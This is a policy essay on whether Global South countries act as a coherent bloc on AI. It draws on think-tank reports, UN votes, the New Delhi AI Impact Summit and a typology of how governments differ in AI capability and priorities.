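# Is the Global South a coherent bloc on artificial intelligence? The think-tank debate

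## What "Global South" means in AI policy and what would make it a bloc

The "Global South" refers to the developing and mostly postcolonial countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Middle East and the Pacific. Since about 2020, officials and researchers who work on artificial intelligence have quickly taken up the term, mostly when discussing who should have a say over the technology. Policy institutes disagree on whether these countries have enough in common to act as a bloc on AI, meaning a group of states that share interests, take common positions and stay united even when a separate deal would benefit one of them more.

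If more than a hundred governments bargained together, they could press for cheaper access to AI and a role in writing its rules. If they share only a label, each bargains alone, most of them as small customers. CGTN's *Global South seeks seat at AI governance table* (2026) reports that Minette Libom Li Likeng, Cameroon's minister of posts and telecommunications, opened a forum at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2026 by demanding that the Global South stop being a passive consumer of foreign technology and of standards set without it. She spoke on behalf of the group, but it is unclear whether the group can back up her demand.

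Much of the bargaining would be over compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run AI models. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, cite a count of more than 4,400 data centres in the United States and about 260 in all of Africa. A country that cannot train its own model can still use an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and adapt, though running it also takes hardware. Some governments want more and talk of sovereign AI, a state's effort to control the AI it depends on, in whole or in part. Few expect to build everything at home, and Cai and Guan describe the usual aim as depending less on any single foreign supplier. Several of the states that try are middle powers, which have real influence but far less AI capability than the United States or China. Middle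 powers include India and Brazil in the Global South, and Canada and South Korea outside it.

### Where the term comes from

Carl Oglesby, an American New Left activist, seems to have coined the term in 1969, at the height of the Vietnam War, in a magazine article attacking the North's dominance over "the global South". *The Term “Global South” Is Surging. It Should Be Retired* (Patrick and Huggins, 2023) traces the term's later history. At the time, most Western analysts divided the world into a First World of the United States and its allies, a Second World of the Soviet Union and its satellites, and a Third World of developing and often non-aligned states. In 1980 a commission under Willy Brandt, the former West German chancellor, published a map with a line dividing richer countries from poorer ones. The line ran from the Rio Grande through the Mediterranean and across Central Asia to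 the Pacific, and dipped to put Australia and New Zealand among the rich.

"Global South" replaced "Third World" after the Cold War, when there was no longer a Second World and the older term had come to sound insulting. Dados and Connell argue in *The Global South* that the new term also shifts attention from how developed a country is to how much power it has. The war in Ukraine brought the term back into the news because many leading countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America would not side with NATO (Heine 2023).

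Long before that, in June 1964, seventy-seven developing countries founded the Group of 77 at the end of the first UN Conference on Trade and Development in Geneva. The group now has 134 members and exists to negotiate jointly on economic questions inside the UN system. A chair from Africa, Asia-Pacific or Latin America and the Caribbean speaks for it for a year at a time. Members fund its work, and it has chapters at several UN offices, including those in Nairobi and Vienna.

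BRICS is a much smaller and looser group. Brazil, Russia, India and China started it, South Africa joined in 2011, and Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Indonesia have joined since 2024. Saudi Arabia's status is unclear. The official BRICS website under Brazil's 2025 presidency gives the number of members as ten but lists eleven, including Saudi Arabia. BRICS has no founding treaty, budget or secretariat, and it admits members by consensus. Its members account for about 40 percent of world output at purchasing-power parity.

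That weight is hard to use when members disagree. In May 2026 the BRICS foreign ministers could not agree on a joint statement about the war between the United States and Iran, because Iran and the UAE could not reconcile their positions. The leaders agreed on a declaration in September, after talks that ran into the early hours. According to The Pioneer's *BRICS reaches consensus on New Delhi declaration after West Asia differences* (2026), the compromise relied on general principles and avoided blaming particular countries.

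### Disputed members

There is no universally accepted list of Global South countries. *Moving Beyond the Term "Global South" in AI Ethics and Policy* (Radiya-Dixit and Christin, 2025) gives the usual definition, which covers Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, Asia and the Middle East (except Israel, Japan and South Korea), and Oceania (except Australia and New Zealand). *The Global South in Search of Leadership*, a Heinrich Böll Foundation article by a Chinese scholar, counts every country outside the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies. That would add Russia and exclude Mexico, Chile, Colombia and Costa Rica. BRICS describes itself as a forum for the Global South, but the regions it names in its definition of the term don't include East Asia or the Middle East, where several of its members are.

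China is the hardest country to classify, and its claim to belong goes back decades. It attended the 1955 conference of Asian and African states at Bandung in Indonesia, and in 1974 Deng Xiaoping told the UN General Assembly that "China belongs to the Third World". The Quincy Institute's *China Is Not the Global South* (2024) recounts this history, though its title rejects the claim. Xi Jinping called China a member of the Global South in August 2023, and Beijing repeated the claim in a white paper of June 2026.

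China's position in the world economy counts against this. RSIS's *One Label, Two Languages and Three Fronts* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore international studies school, points out that developing countries owe China more than a quarter of their external debt, and that in 2025 China gave up the special treatment the World Trade Organization allows developing members. India leaves China out of its "Voice of the Global South" summits. China pays into the Group of 77 and joins its statements but does not regard itself as a member, so the group uses the compromise name "the Group of 77 and China" (Wikipedia, *Group of 77*).

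The case for leaving China out of the Global South is stronger on AI than on trade or debt, because China is one of the two main suppliers with whom the other countries would be bargaining. Cai and Guan, though they write from Shanghai, define the Global South in AI as countries outside the core of the AI value chain, of infrastructure supply and of rule-making. They use China as a benchmark and observe that virtually no country in the group comes close to it or the United States across the board.

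The Gulf monarchies are hard to classify because they are wealthy. Their geography and memberships place them in the Global South, since the UAE belongs to BRICS and Qatar hosted the Group of 77's summit in 2005. But a commentary from the Gulf Research Center lists "the Global South" with Europe, Russia and India as outside partners that Gulf states balance among, which suggests that its author does not count the Gulf states as part of the Global South. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The forthcoming 'Fourth Pole'*, an opinion piece in a UAE newspaper, takes nearly the opposite view and imagines a Gulf-India axis that leads the developing world.

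### Should anyone still use the term?

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington institute, has published two different answers, and Stewart Patrick, who directs its programme on global order, contributed to both. In one, Patrick and Huggins argue that analysts should use the term far more sparingly, though they call for retiring it in their title. They object that it groups some 130 countries that have little in common. Income per head, adjusted for prices, was $28,150 in Malaysia and $3,250 in Zambia. Freedom House, which scores political rights and civil liberties, gave Uruguay 96 and Syria 1. The label also doesn't predict how a government will align itself. When the General Assembly voted on a demand that Russia withdraw from Ukraine, more than 60 percent of the Global South sided with Ukraine and about a third abstained. They conclude that Western governments should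 deal with individual countries.

Hogan and Patrick (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Global South*, accept nearly all of this. They add that Burundi's output per head, at $259, is under 4 percent of Colombia's, and that some analysts speak of a "South of the global South", poorer states over which China and India loom much as the North looms over the rest. They disagree with the earlier article about the term's purpose. They think it was never much of a description, and that governments use it to voice a grievance that the world economy still follows a colonial pattern and keeps them at the bottom. Governments have organised around that grievance since Bandung. Whether or not it is fair, it influences what they do, and a Western diplomat who dismisses it will misread them.

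Both articles could be right, but neither settles whether there is a bloc, because very different states can form a coalition and a shared grievance does not guarantee one.

Both also advise Western policymakers, but the institutes in this debate write for different audiences. Carnegie, the Brookings Institution and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) are in Washington and write mainly for American officials and legislators, CSIS with a particular focus on national security. Chatham House in London addresses the British government and its European neighbours. The Observer Research Foundation (ORF) in New Delhi runs a large annual conference with India's foreign ministry, and much of its work explains Indian policy or advises on it. The South Centre in Geneva is an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries and briefs their negotiators. Fudan's Center for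 Global AI Innovative Governance released Cai and Guan's report at the Shanghai conference, and its website relays Beijing's plans for a China-led AI organisation. A Chinese centre has some reason to describe the South as united, which makes more credible the report's judgement that the South is "neither a monolithic bloc nor a passive rule-taker".

### "Global Majority" and the AI divide

People who work on the ethics of AI argue more about the term itself. Radiya-Dixit and Christin interviewed 20 scholars and practitioners, who often felt that "Global South" implied places that are all alike, behind, and unable to understand technology. Many felt they had to use it anyway, because American funders and journals recognise it. Some preferred "Majority World", which is similar to "Global Majority", because both names reflect the fact that most people live in these countries. Radiya-Dixit and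 Christin doubt that a new name will help for long, since "Global South" was itself once the polite replacement. Twenty interviews, mostly with academics and people in non-profits, are weak evidence of how governments feel. But a South African in a government research organisation did make one remark relevant to diplomacy, saying of the Chinese that "their Global South and our Global South [are] not the same".

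In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) use the newer name, "Global Majority", for countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have gone through socioeconomic marginalisation and whose communities have been "racialized into ethnic minority groupings". They spend little time defending the name and focus on how older gaps in schooling and infrastructure turn into gaps in AI, which they call the AI divide.

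The disadvantage in AI begins in childhood. An estimated 70 percent of children in low- and middle-income countries cannot read a simple text by the age of ten. Universities lack computing equipment and specialist teachers, and many of the researchers they train leave for better pay abroad. Only 27 percent of people in low-income countries and 37 percent in Africa are online, compared with 67 percent worldwide. Data about these populations is therefore scarce, so companies elsewhere train models largely without it, and these countries import systems that fit them badly. They then have little influence when others write the rules for AI.

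This is probably the best case for a common interest in AI, but it applies to some members much more than others. Okolo and Raji themselves treat China as an exception, since it holds almost 70 percent of the world's AI patents, and note that India is building serious capability. The figures on internet access fit Chad far better than the UAE.

### Three tests

A shared shortage gives governments a reason to cooperate. Whether they amount to a bloc also depends on whether they want the same things, take the same public positions and vote the same way, and act together when that means giving something up.

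Climate policy shows how interests within the Global South can differ. Patrick and Huggins pair Costa Rica, a leader in clean energy, with Nigeria, which depends on oil. Both governments could well sign a demand for more climate finance from the North, but they would have a harder time agreeing on how fast the world should stop burning oil. The equivalent question for AI is whether a state that sells data-centre capacity wants the same deal as a state that has to rent it.

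Common positions are easier to find. In December 2022 the General Assembly voted on a resolution to revive the New International Economic Order, a 1970s programme for better terms of trade, technology transfer and tighter control of multinational companies. Hogan and Patrick observe that the vote followed Brandt's line almost exactly. The United States, Canada, Europe, Japan, South Korea, Israel, Australia and New Zealand voted against, Türkiye abstained, and nearly everyone else voted in favour. That unity is impressive, but voting together was easy because such resolutions are not binding.

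The fate of the original programme shows that joint action can require governments to give up money they need. Developing countries got it through the General Assembly without a vote in 1974, and successive American administrations fought it. During the debt crisis of the 1980s, governments that had championed it needed cash from the International Monetary Fund, and many adopted the free-market policies they had been resisting in order to get the money. More generally, Cai and Guan point out that joint action takes staff and money, and that the countries that need it most can least afford it.

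Hard bargaining by individual states is also easily mistaken for joint action. The RSIS commentary describes how Indonesia pushed Chinese nickel miners to invest in local industry, how Brazil put anti-dumping duties on Chinese goods, and how Angola pressed for debt relief. In each case, one state used its leverage for itself. A country can also practise digital non-alignment, the policy of using technology from rival powers without joining either one's camp, on its own. For AI, joint action would mean something like a government turning down cheap chips or a new data centre because accepting would weaken other countries' bargaining position.

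## Shared demands at the UN, in regional bodies and in New Delhi

Of the three tests, a Southern bloc is most likely to pass the one on common positions. Governments with little else in common make nearly the same complaints about AI: they have too little compute, foreign companies process their people's data abroad, and other countries write the rules.

*Leading Global Artificial Intelligence Governance from Outcomes to Impact*, a May 2026 South Centre brief by Aishwarya Narayanan and Danish, puts the cost of building a data centre in the Asia-Pacific region at a minimum of $5 million to $6 million per megawatt. Building in Africa can cost 10 to 20 percent more than the world average, and harsh tropical climates often add 15 to 25 percent to maintenance costs. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a $3 billion Global Fund for AI to help. At the Asia-Pacific price, the whole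 fund would build at most 500 to 600 megawatts and leave nothing for the skills and data it is also supposed to pay for.

*Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025), a study from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, documents the other two parts. The African Union fears that foreign firms will take data from Africa, use it to build AI systems elsewhere and sell those systems back to Africans. It also complained in 2024 that most meetings on AI take place in rich countries, where travel is expensive. The same year, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) pointed out that only seven of the UN's 193 members took part in all the major initiatives on governing AI, while 118, mostly in the Global South, took part in none.

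Signé (2026) of Brookings argues in *How to bridge the global AI divide* that there is still time to shape AI so that everyone prospers from it, which would make a joint complaint worthwhile.

### Ten themes in four forums

Turobov and colleagues offer probably the best evidence that governments agree on more than the complaint. They collected 327 documents that four forums issued between 2015 and 2024: 99 from the African Union, 85 from ASEAN, 72 from APEC (a trade forum of 21 Pacific economies) and 71 from the G20 group of large economies. They used a language model for the first round of coding, then checked the quotations by hand, worked out the themes themselves and mapped which forum dealt with which theme. They counted a forum as dealing with a theme if the theme came up at least eight times.

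Ten themes met that threshold in all four forums: digital transformation, the digital economy, "transformative AI", gender equality, policy development, education and skills, international cooperation, work, climate and the environment, and AI strategy. Another five, including data governance and cybersecurity, met it in three.

The forums pursue these themes by different means. Turobov and colleagues call this "functional equivalence," meaning that different rules can do the same job. To keep algorithms from discriminating, for example, APEC recommends regulatory sandboxes, where companies test a system under supervision. ASEAN wants whoever deploys a system to build in safeguards. The African Union and the G20 put more weight on training data that represents the people affected. Under functional equivalence, a government need not copy another's law if its own protects people equally well.

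Agreement is harder to find on data. The African Union's 2022 framework favours data sovereignty, the principle that a state should control data produced in its territory or passing through its networks. APEC and the G20 want data to cross borders because they expect this to raise productivity. If a foreign company wanted to train a diagnostic model on scans from hospitals in Ghana, data sovereignty would allow Ghana to keep the scans in the country and ask for something in return for their use, such as a local data centre. With free data flows, the company could take the scans abroad as long as it met common standards.

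Turobov and colleagues concede that nobody can merge these approaches into a single framework, but they call them functionally equivalent because each suits the members of the forum that chose it. That uses the term too loosely. A sandbox and a safeguard might both make a lending algorithm fairer, but Ghana's control over the scans affects a different outcome, which is who makes money from them.

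The two sides also share members. Seven ASEAN states, including Indonesia and Vietnam, belong to APEC, and South Africa belongs to both the African Union and the G20. If the same government endorses data sovereignty in one forum and free flows in another, the documents are better evidence of how the forums differ than of what the government wants. ASEAN may not belong on the protective side, where Turobov and colleagues put it. Part of their evidence is a statement about developing language models that suit local languages, a goal compatible with either policy. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a proposed ASEAN digital economy agreement meant to support trusted cross-border data flows.

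There is a more basic problem with using the ten themes as evidence of a Southern bloc. APEC and the G20 include the United States, Japan and other rich countries, so the themes are as much theirs as the South's. Eight mentions is also a low bar when the African Union's documents bring up digital transformation 66 times, and "education and skills" would probably turn up in any large pile of government papers on AI. (The study also wrongly counts Argentina, Brazil, Colombia and Uruguay as members of APEC, though this hardly affects the themes.)

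Turobov and colleagues argue that most of the world is solving practical problems with AI without waiting to see whether American, Chinese or European rules win. They weren't trying to prove that there is a Southern bloc. They anticipate the objection that none of this is enforceable, and reply that training and peer pressure can replace penalties. That might be enough to get a regulator to audit an algorithm, but it seems unlikely to stop a government from taking a better offer for itself.

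J.P. Singh, a political scientist at George Mason University, compared national AI strategies and found the South more divided. In *AI's shadow global governance* (Arab News, 2026), he argues that weaker countries are learning from each other, and cites India Stack, India's digital identity and payments system, which other developing countries are copying. The essay draws on *Diffusion of Power and Multiplexed Governance*, by Singh, Dua and Shehu, published in *International Affairs* in March 2026.

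Their working paper covers the strategies of 53 countries, along with documents from the European Union and six organisations in or close to the UN. They used topic modelling, a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together into topics and estimates how much of each document belongs to each topic. The United States and China each had one of the 18 topics to itself. Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Peru and Uruguay shared a topic with Spain. India, Uganda, Mauritius, Egypt, Qatar and the UAE shared a different one with the World Bank. India, Uganda, Qatar and the UAE also shared a topic with most EU members. Singh and colleagues had expected more overlap between regions of the Global South than they found.

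Topic modelling also has weaknesses. It may have grouped Spain with the Latin American countries partly because of vocabulary, since "ejes", Spanish for "axes", is one of the words that mark the group. Similar wording also can't show whether one government copied another, or which one did. Still, the two studies fit together fairly well. Governments write about the same subjects but differ in what they put first, and Singh and colleagues also found that start-ups, training and the risks of algorithms came up almost everywhere.

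### The record at the UN

The Group of 77 has spoken repeatedly about AI at the UN. In January 2026, it told the organisers of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance that developing countries lacked infrastructure, connectivity and skills, and that governments should stay at the centre of the talks.

The group's gains are harder to identify. The General Assembly adopted its first three resolutions on civilian AI without a recorded vote. The United States led the first, 78/265, on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, which passed in March 2024 with more than 120 co-sponsors. China led the second, 78/311, on helping developing countries build AI capacity, which passed in July 2024 with more than 140 co-sponsors and American support. Spain and Costa Rica ran the negotiations on the third, 79/325, which passed in August 2025 and set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and the Global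 Dialogue.

According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77, then said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" in the negotiations without giving up its core demands for capacity-building and a real say. The European Union was also pleased, and stressed the panel's independence and the role of non-governmental participants. A text that all sides accept is not evidence that one of them acted as a bloc.

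Recorded votes are more informative. In February 2026 the United States insisted on a recorded vote on the appointment of the AI panel's 40 members, because it considered the panel an overreach by the UN. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports 117 votes in favour, 2 against and 2 abstentions. Just before the vote, Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77, regretted that it was being held. Paraguay and Tunisia both belong to the group, but Paraguay voted with the United States and Tunisia abstained.

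There were only two defections despite open American opposition, which may be the best single piece of evidence for Southern unity on AI. But 72 UN members did not vote, and many of the 117 must have been rich countries, since the EU, Canada, Australia and South Korea all welcomed the panel. Supporting it also committed Southern governments to little, because the panel only assesses evidence and its members serve in a personal capacity.

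A November 2026 vote on a Russian-drafted AI resolution in the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, went very differently. The resolution made familiar Southern demands, calling for wider access for developing countries and opposing the monopolisation of AI by a few states or companies. *UN General Assembly Committee Adopts AI Resolution Proposed by Russia* (Aleshin, 2026), a report for the Russian state outlet Vesti, quotes a Russian diplomat describing it as a text about technology for everyone. *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from Sputnik, also Russian state media, presented the result as a victory over Western opposition.

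The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Even if all 79 votes in favor came from the Group of 77, more than fifty of its 134 members did not support the draft. Only ten UN members took no part, so more than forty of the group must have voted no or abstained. Some may have disliked the sponsor, seen no need for another text on the UN's role, or given way to American and European objections. The group's members shared the demand, but they did not vote together when it came in a Russian draft that the West opposed.

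Military AI divides the South in other ways. In December 2025 the Assembly demanded that humans keep control over the command systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons, including North Korea. The other three were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), a commentary from India's Observer Research Foundation, describes the main divide as one between nuclear and non-nuclear states, which puts Southern countries on both sides.

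A broader resolution on military AI passed the same month by 167 votes to 5, with Burundi and North Korea again opposed. India voted for it but abstained on two paragraphs. India's Permanent Mission to the UN wrote in *India’s Explanations of Vote (POST VOTING)* (2025) that India does not accept human rights law obligations in armed conflict, where it thinks humanitarian law applies. The corresponding committee vote a year earlier was 165 to 2 with 6 abstentions, including Ethiopia's, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. These votes are weak evidence of where Southern states stand on access to chips or models, but they show that those states have no settled common position on AI in general.

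The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. Its main product was a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would link existing initiatives without creating a global regulator. Costa Rica suggested that countries aim for minimum compatibility by 2027, through measures such as shared terms, comparable risk categories and a common way to report incidents.

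Chatham House considers this useful because it would let small coalitions move ahead without waiting for everyone. Some could pool computing power, and others could agree on standards for detecting deepfakes. It cites Brazil's national AI plan, which supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners. It also acknowledges that the Dialogue can't bind the United States or China, or compete with Pax Silica, the US-led grouping on chips, compute and critical minerals, or with WAICO, the China-led AI organisation that dates from the same month. Chatham House has in mind issue-based coordination, meaning cooperation on one concrete matter without a standing alliance, and its coalitions could include Europeans as easily as Africans.

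The UN chose Geneva and New York for the first two sessions of the Dialogue. Narayanan and Danish object that visas and logistics keep Southern participants away from both cities. They want the third session held in the Global South, and they cite New Delhi as proof that this can work.

### What New Delhi promised

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the fourth in a series that began in Britain in 2023 and continued in Seoul and Paris, and the first in the Global South. The early summits concentrated on the safety of advanced AI. India made access and development the main subjects. Delegations from more than a hundred countries and international organisations attended.

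The New Delhi Declaration covers seven areas, from "democratising AI resources" to training workers. Its signatories endorsed open-source AI and energy-efficient infrastructure. They also took note of several new initiatives, including a charter to promote affordable access to basic AI resources and the Global AI Impact Commons, a platform where countries can find and copy applications that have worked elsewhere. All of this is voluntary. Separately, AI companies committed to sharing insights into how people use AI and to improving how they test their systems across languages and cultures.

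*The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda of sovereignty*, by the Cape Town policy institute Research ICT Africa, welcomes the summit's broader agenda but calls its commitments "minimal and operationally thin". Governments did not settle how to fill the gaps in computing power and capital that hinder "democratising" AI. Investors' pledges of about $250 billion for infrastructure and research overshadowed what the governments agreed. The institute also regrets that middle powers formed no new coalition in New Delhi. The earlier summit in Paris had produced a coalition on AI's environmental effects, and in Seoul ten governments and the EU had agreed to link their AI safety institutes.

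That last complaint bears on whether there is a bloc. The summit gave Southern governments a friendly host, an agenda focused on their concerns and most of the relevant ministers in one city. If they had wanted to agree on joint purchases of compute, for example, they had few better opportunities.

The New Delhi signatories include many countries from both sides, so the list doesn't distinguish the South from the North. The exact split is unclear, because Research ICT Africa's figures of 75 percent Southern and 35 percent Northern add up to 110 percent. Research ICT Africa counted 88 signatories, and the South Centre brief gives 92 by March 2026. Paris had 61, without the United States and Britain, and the first summit had 29. At least 42 of the Group of 77's members had not signed the New Delhi text by March, and the true number must be higher because some of the 92 signatories are Northern.

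Northern signatures are good news for anyone who wants a worldwide agreement, but they make the declaration poor evidence of a Southern bloc. A bloc bargaining together would ask the countries that own the chips and models for something they would rather not give. Those countries could sign the declaration because it obliges them to give nothing. New Delhi does show that a Southern host can change what an AI summit is about, and Narayanan and Danish hope to carry the summit's priorities into the UN, where they could become firmer commitments.

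### Whose agenda is it?

Some analysts suspect that the South's common position on AI is partly a Chinese position that other states have backed. *AI cooperation under the shadow of China's Digital Silk Road*, published in February 2026 by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council in Washington, studies the programme through which China builds digital infrastructure abroad. According to DFRLab, the programme has expanded since 2023 from cables and telecom networks into standards, training and diplomacy on AI governance. China has been especially effective at the UN and in groups such as BRICS and the Group of 77, where it frames AI as a matter of development, capacity-building and sovereignty. DFRLab names Saudi Arabia, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Vietnam and Cuba among the states whose positions align with China's.

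The timeline is evidence against the strong version of this claim. Developing countries asked for technology transfer in 1974, as part of the New International Economic Order. African ministers called for a common African approach to AI in 2019, and the African Union published its case for data sovereignty in 2022, both before the shift that DFRLab describes. DFRLab itself observes that Chinese narratives gain legitimacy because they are designed to reflect what developing countries already want. Southern governments also do not simply adopt what China proposes. In 2024 ASEAN's leaders only "noted" China's initiative on AI governance, which Turobov and colleagues read as acknowledgement without endorsement.

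A weaker version of the objection is more plausible. Even if China did not invent the demands, it can help decide which get the most attention. The Group of 77 wants governments to stay at the centre of the Global Dialogue, while the EU wants companies, researchers and civil society to have a large role. Many Southern governments would take the group's side without Chinese prompting. That position also suits Beijing, which has less interest in Southern complaints about surveillance or the power of states over their citizens' data.

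## Gulf investors, middle powers and least developed countries

The best argument against a Southern bloc on AI starts from the fact that countries' interests depend on what they own, though the conflict may not show until they have to agree on a price. The UAE and Cambodia could both sign a UN statement calling for affordable compute. But the UAE has invested heavily in data centres and wants customers for them, while Cambodia gets most of its AI from foreign companies. If data centres have to charge less, Cambodia gains and the UAE earns a lower return.

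Cai and Guan make this argument in the most detail. They sort governments by what they can do with AI and what they want from it.

### Four types of government

Cai and Guan rate each country's AI capacity on five measures: infrastructure (data centres, chips, electricity and networks), research (publications, patents and models in local languages), capital (private investment and start-ups), skills (among officials as well as engineers) and institutions (data-protection laws, regulators and a national AI strategy). They then place the country in a low, medium or medium-high tier.

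Cai and Guan then identify each government's top priority, judging by its strategies, draft laws, budgets and partnerships more than by its speeches. That priority might be economic development, safety rules (often on the European model), control over the country's own technology, or work through regional and international bodies. The four priorities and three tiers make twelve combinations, from which they pick out four main types.

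Development-first governments have low or medium capability and want AI mainly for farming, health, schools and public services. Most African Union members are in this group, including Nigeria, Kenya, Rwanda, Ghana and Senegal. Rwanda approved Africa's first national AI policy in 2023 but has only about three data centres. Rule-balancing governments have medium capability and coordinate regionally. The standard example is ASEAN, especially Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia. ASEAN's voluntary guidelines let members avoid a stark choice between American, European and Chinese rules.

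Sovereignty-shaping governments have medium-high capability and want their own rules and technology. Cai and Guan list India, Brazil, the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Egypt, Mexico and, on some issues, South Africa. They distinguish India and Brazil, which mostly want to influence the international agenda, from the UAE and Saudi Arabia, which use energy revenue to become computing hubs. External-embedding governments have little capability and take most of their rules from the EU, UNESCO or regional organisations. Examples are the Pacific and Caribbean islands, Cambodia, Costa Rica and Uruguay.

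Most of the least developed countries (LDCs), the UN's category for the poorest and most economically vulnerable states, have low AI capability. Cai and Guan propose that within three years each LDC should have at least three to five certified technical staff who can regulate AI. Such a modest target suggests that LDCs have very few such staff now.

Some of the placings are debatable. Uruguay is in the weakest group, although it ranks 55th in the world for its government's readiness to use AI, ahead of South Africa (65th) and Mexico (77th). Cai and Guan call it a borderline case. They also concede that they cover about 22 countries and regions out of more than 150 economies, that their data come from different years, and that the tiers rest partly on estimates. These problems do little to weaken their main point, because no reasonable correction would place Fiji close to India.

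Their Chinese affiliation could bias them either way. China has a diplomatic reason to play down such differences. It also has a commercial reason to stress them, because Chinese companies sell AI to these countries and would get worse terms if their customers bargained together.

### Why no third pole?

Cai and Guan give three reasons why the South is unlikely to become a "third pole" in AI governance soon. The gap in capability is too wide, governments want different kinds of rules, and they depend on different suppliers. Some rely on American cloud services, others on Chinese equipment and open-weight models, and others on European legal templates.

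The most serious obstacle to joint bargaining may be that Southern countries use different suppliers, so a threat against any one supplier would put some countries at much more risk than others. If Southern governments threatened to boycott American cloud companies to get lower prices, for example, countries that run their public services on Microsoft's cloud would risk a great deal, while those that already use Huawei's would risk very little.

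What Cai and Guan expect instead is issue-based coordination, with governments taking each matter to whichever forum suits it, such as compute prices to the G20, ethics to UNESCO or technology cooperation to BRICS. They offer several early examples:

- Under Brazil's presidency in 2024, the G20's digital ministers called for stronger technological capacity in developing countries.
- India, Brazil and South Africa issued a joint communiqué on AI, data governance and digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems such as digital identity and payments.
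- BRICS leaders, meeting in Kazan in 2024, encouraged exchanges through an AI study group.
- The African Union's strategy calls for data and models that suit African languages, and Masakhane, a network of African researchers, is building multilingual datasets.
- India's national AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission, is adapting open models for local use.

The Indian programme is national policy, so counting it as coordination is odd. Most of the other examples are statements. Masakhane is producing something people in several countries can use, but its members are researchers, not governments. Cai and Guan admit that most coordination so far consists of declarations and working groups, without common funds, joint purchasing or mutual recognition of standards.

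### India, the UAE and Cambodia compared

The three countries below show how much the types differ. Their figures come from Cai and Guan, who take the readiness ranks from Oxford Insights, a British consultancy that covers 195 economies.

| | India | UAE | Cambodia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Sovereignty-shaping | Sovereignty-shaping | External-embedding |
| Government AI readiness rank | 27 | 19 | 118 |
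| People online | 65% | 100% | 68% |
| Data centres | 296 | 57 | 10 |
| Main suppliers | Foreign firms for advanced chips and leading models | American firms for chips, foreign firms for leading models | Chinese and Japanese firms |
| What it seeks abroad | Technology partners and influence over global rules | Partners, talent and a role as a regional hub | Outside help and a voice through ASEAN |

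Cambodia has a slightly larger share of its people online than India does, so internet access cannot explain the gap between them. India's size explains more of it. Roughly half a billion Indians are still offline, so their government knows the problems of poor countries at first hand, but India also has a market that foreign companies want to enter.

The number of data centres is a crude measure of compute, because a small server hall and a large campus each count as one. India also has a public pool of GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, but estimates of its size vary widely. Sharma and Munga (2026), in *South-South AI Collaboration*, put it at about 18,000. ORF Middle East (2026), an affiliate of the Observer Research Foundation, gives roughly 34,000, and Cai and Guan give more than 38,000.

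India wants better terms from the companies that make chips and models. The UAE wants customers and continued US approval of chip sales. Cambodia needs low prices and the freedom to change supplier, but has little to bargain with. Cai and Guan observe that when foreign firms run most of a country's AI market and decide where its data goes, its regulators can do little.

India and the UAE do have something to offer each other. In February 2026, G42, a state-owned Emirati technology group, agreed to set up a supercomputer in India with an Emirati university and Cerebras, an American chip company. It would have a capacity of 8 exaflops, or eight billion billion calculations a second. Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, points out that Emirati money will fund the machine, which will be subject to Indian rules, including a requirement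 to store data in India. The two governments formalised the arrangement in May, when Narendra Modi visited Abu Dhabi.

Joshi sees the deal as evidence that full sovereignty over AI is unrealistic for most countries. She cites a finding that Nvidia alone supplied the GPUs for 52 percent of the AI infrastructure projects that one Washington think tank tracked worldwide. She argues that governments can still choose what to control, an approach she calls "managed interdependence". India will control the data and the rules of use, while the chips remain American.

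That leaves much outside India's control. ORF Middle East reports that in late May 2026 India gained access to Mythos, a restricted model with strong cybersecurity capabilities from the American company Anthropic. On 12 June the White House ordered Anthropic to limit Mythos and its commercial version to Americans. The order lasted less than three weeks, but neither India's market nor its supercomputer deal protected India from it.

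### Gulf states as buyers and sellers

The Gulf states buy American chips, own data centres and hope to sell computing to poorer countries. They have far more money for this than most of the South. ORF Middle East reports that Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, manages about $327 billion, though only part of that goes into AI. African AI start-ups have raised $803 million since 2019.

Some of the Gulf's money goes to the United States. MGX, an Emirati AI fund, helped finance Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. Saudi Arabia has its own AI company, HUMAIN, but most of its partners are American, according to the Washington Institute, an American think tank on the Middle East. Gulf governments also use open Chinese models, a mixture that The Week (2026) calls "hedged alignment".

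Washington's think tanks disagree about whose side this puts the Gulf on. The Middle East Institute's *From Crude to Compute* (2025) predicts that the Gulf could become the world's third great centre of computing power, after the United States and China. The Gulf would run on American technology and so help American companies outcompete China in Africa and South Asia. In a separate article, the institute describes the UAE and Saudi Arabia as potential "backends of AI" for emerging markets and warns that China will fill the gap if Washington turns them away.

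In *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary*, a CSIS analysis, Dhanani (2026) groups the Gulf states with China and India as suppliers whose growing range of technology gives Southern countries new choices. She considers this a challenge to American leadership.

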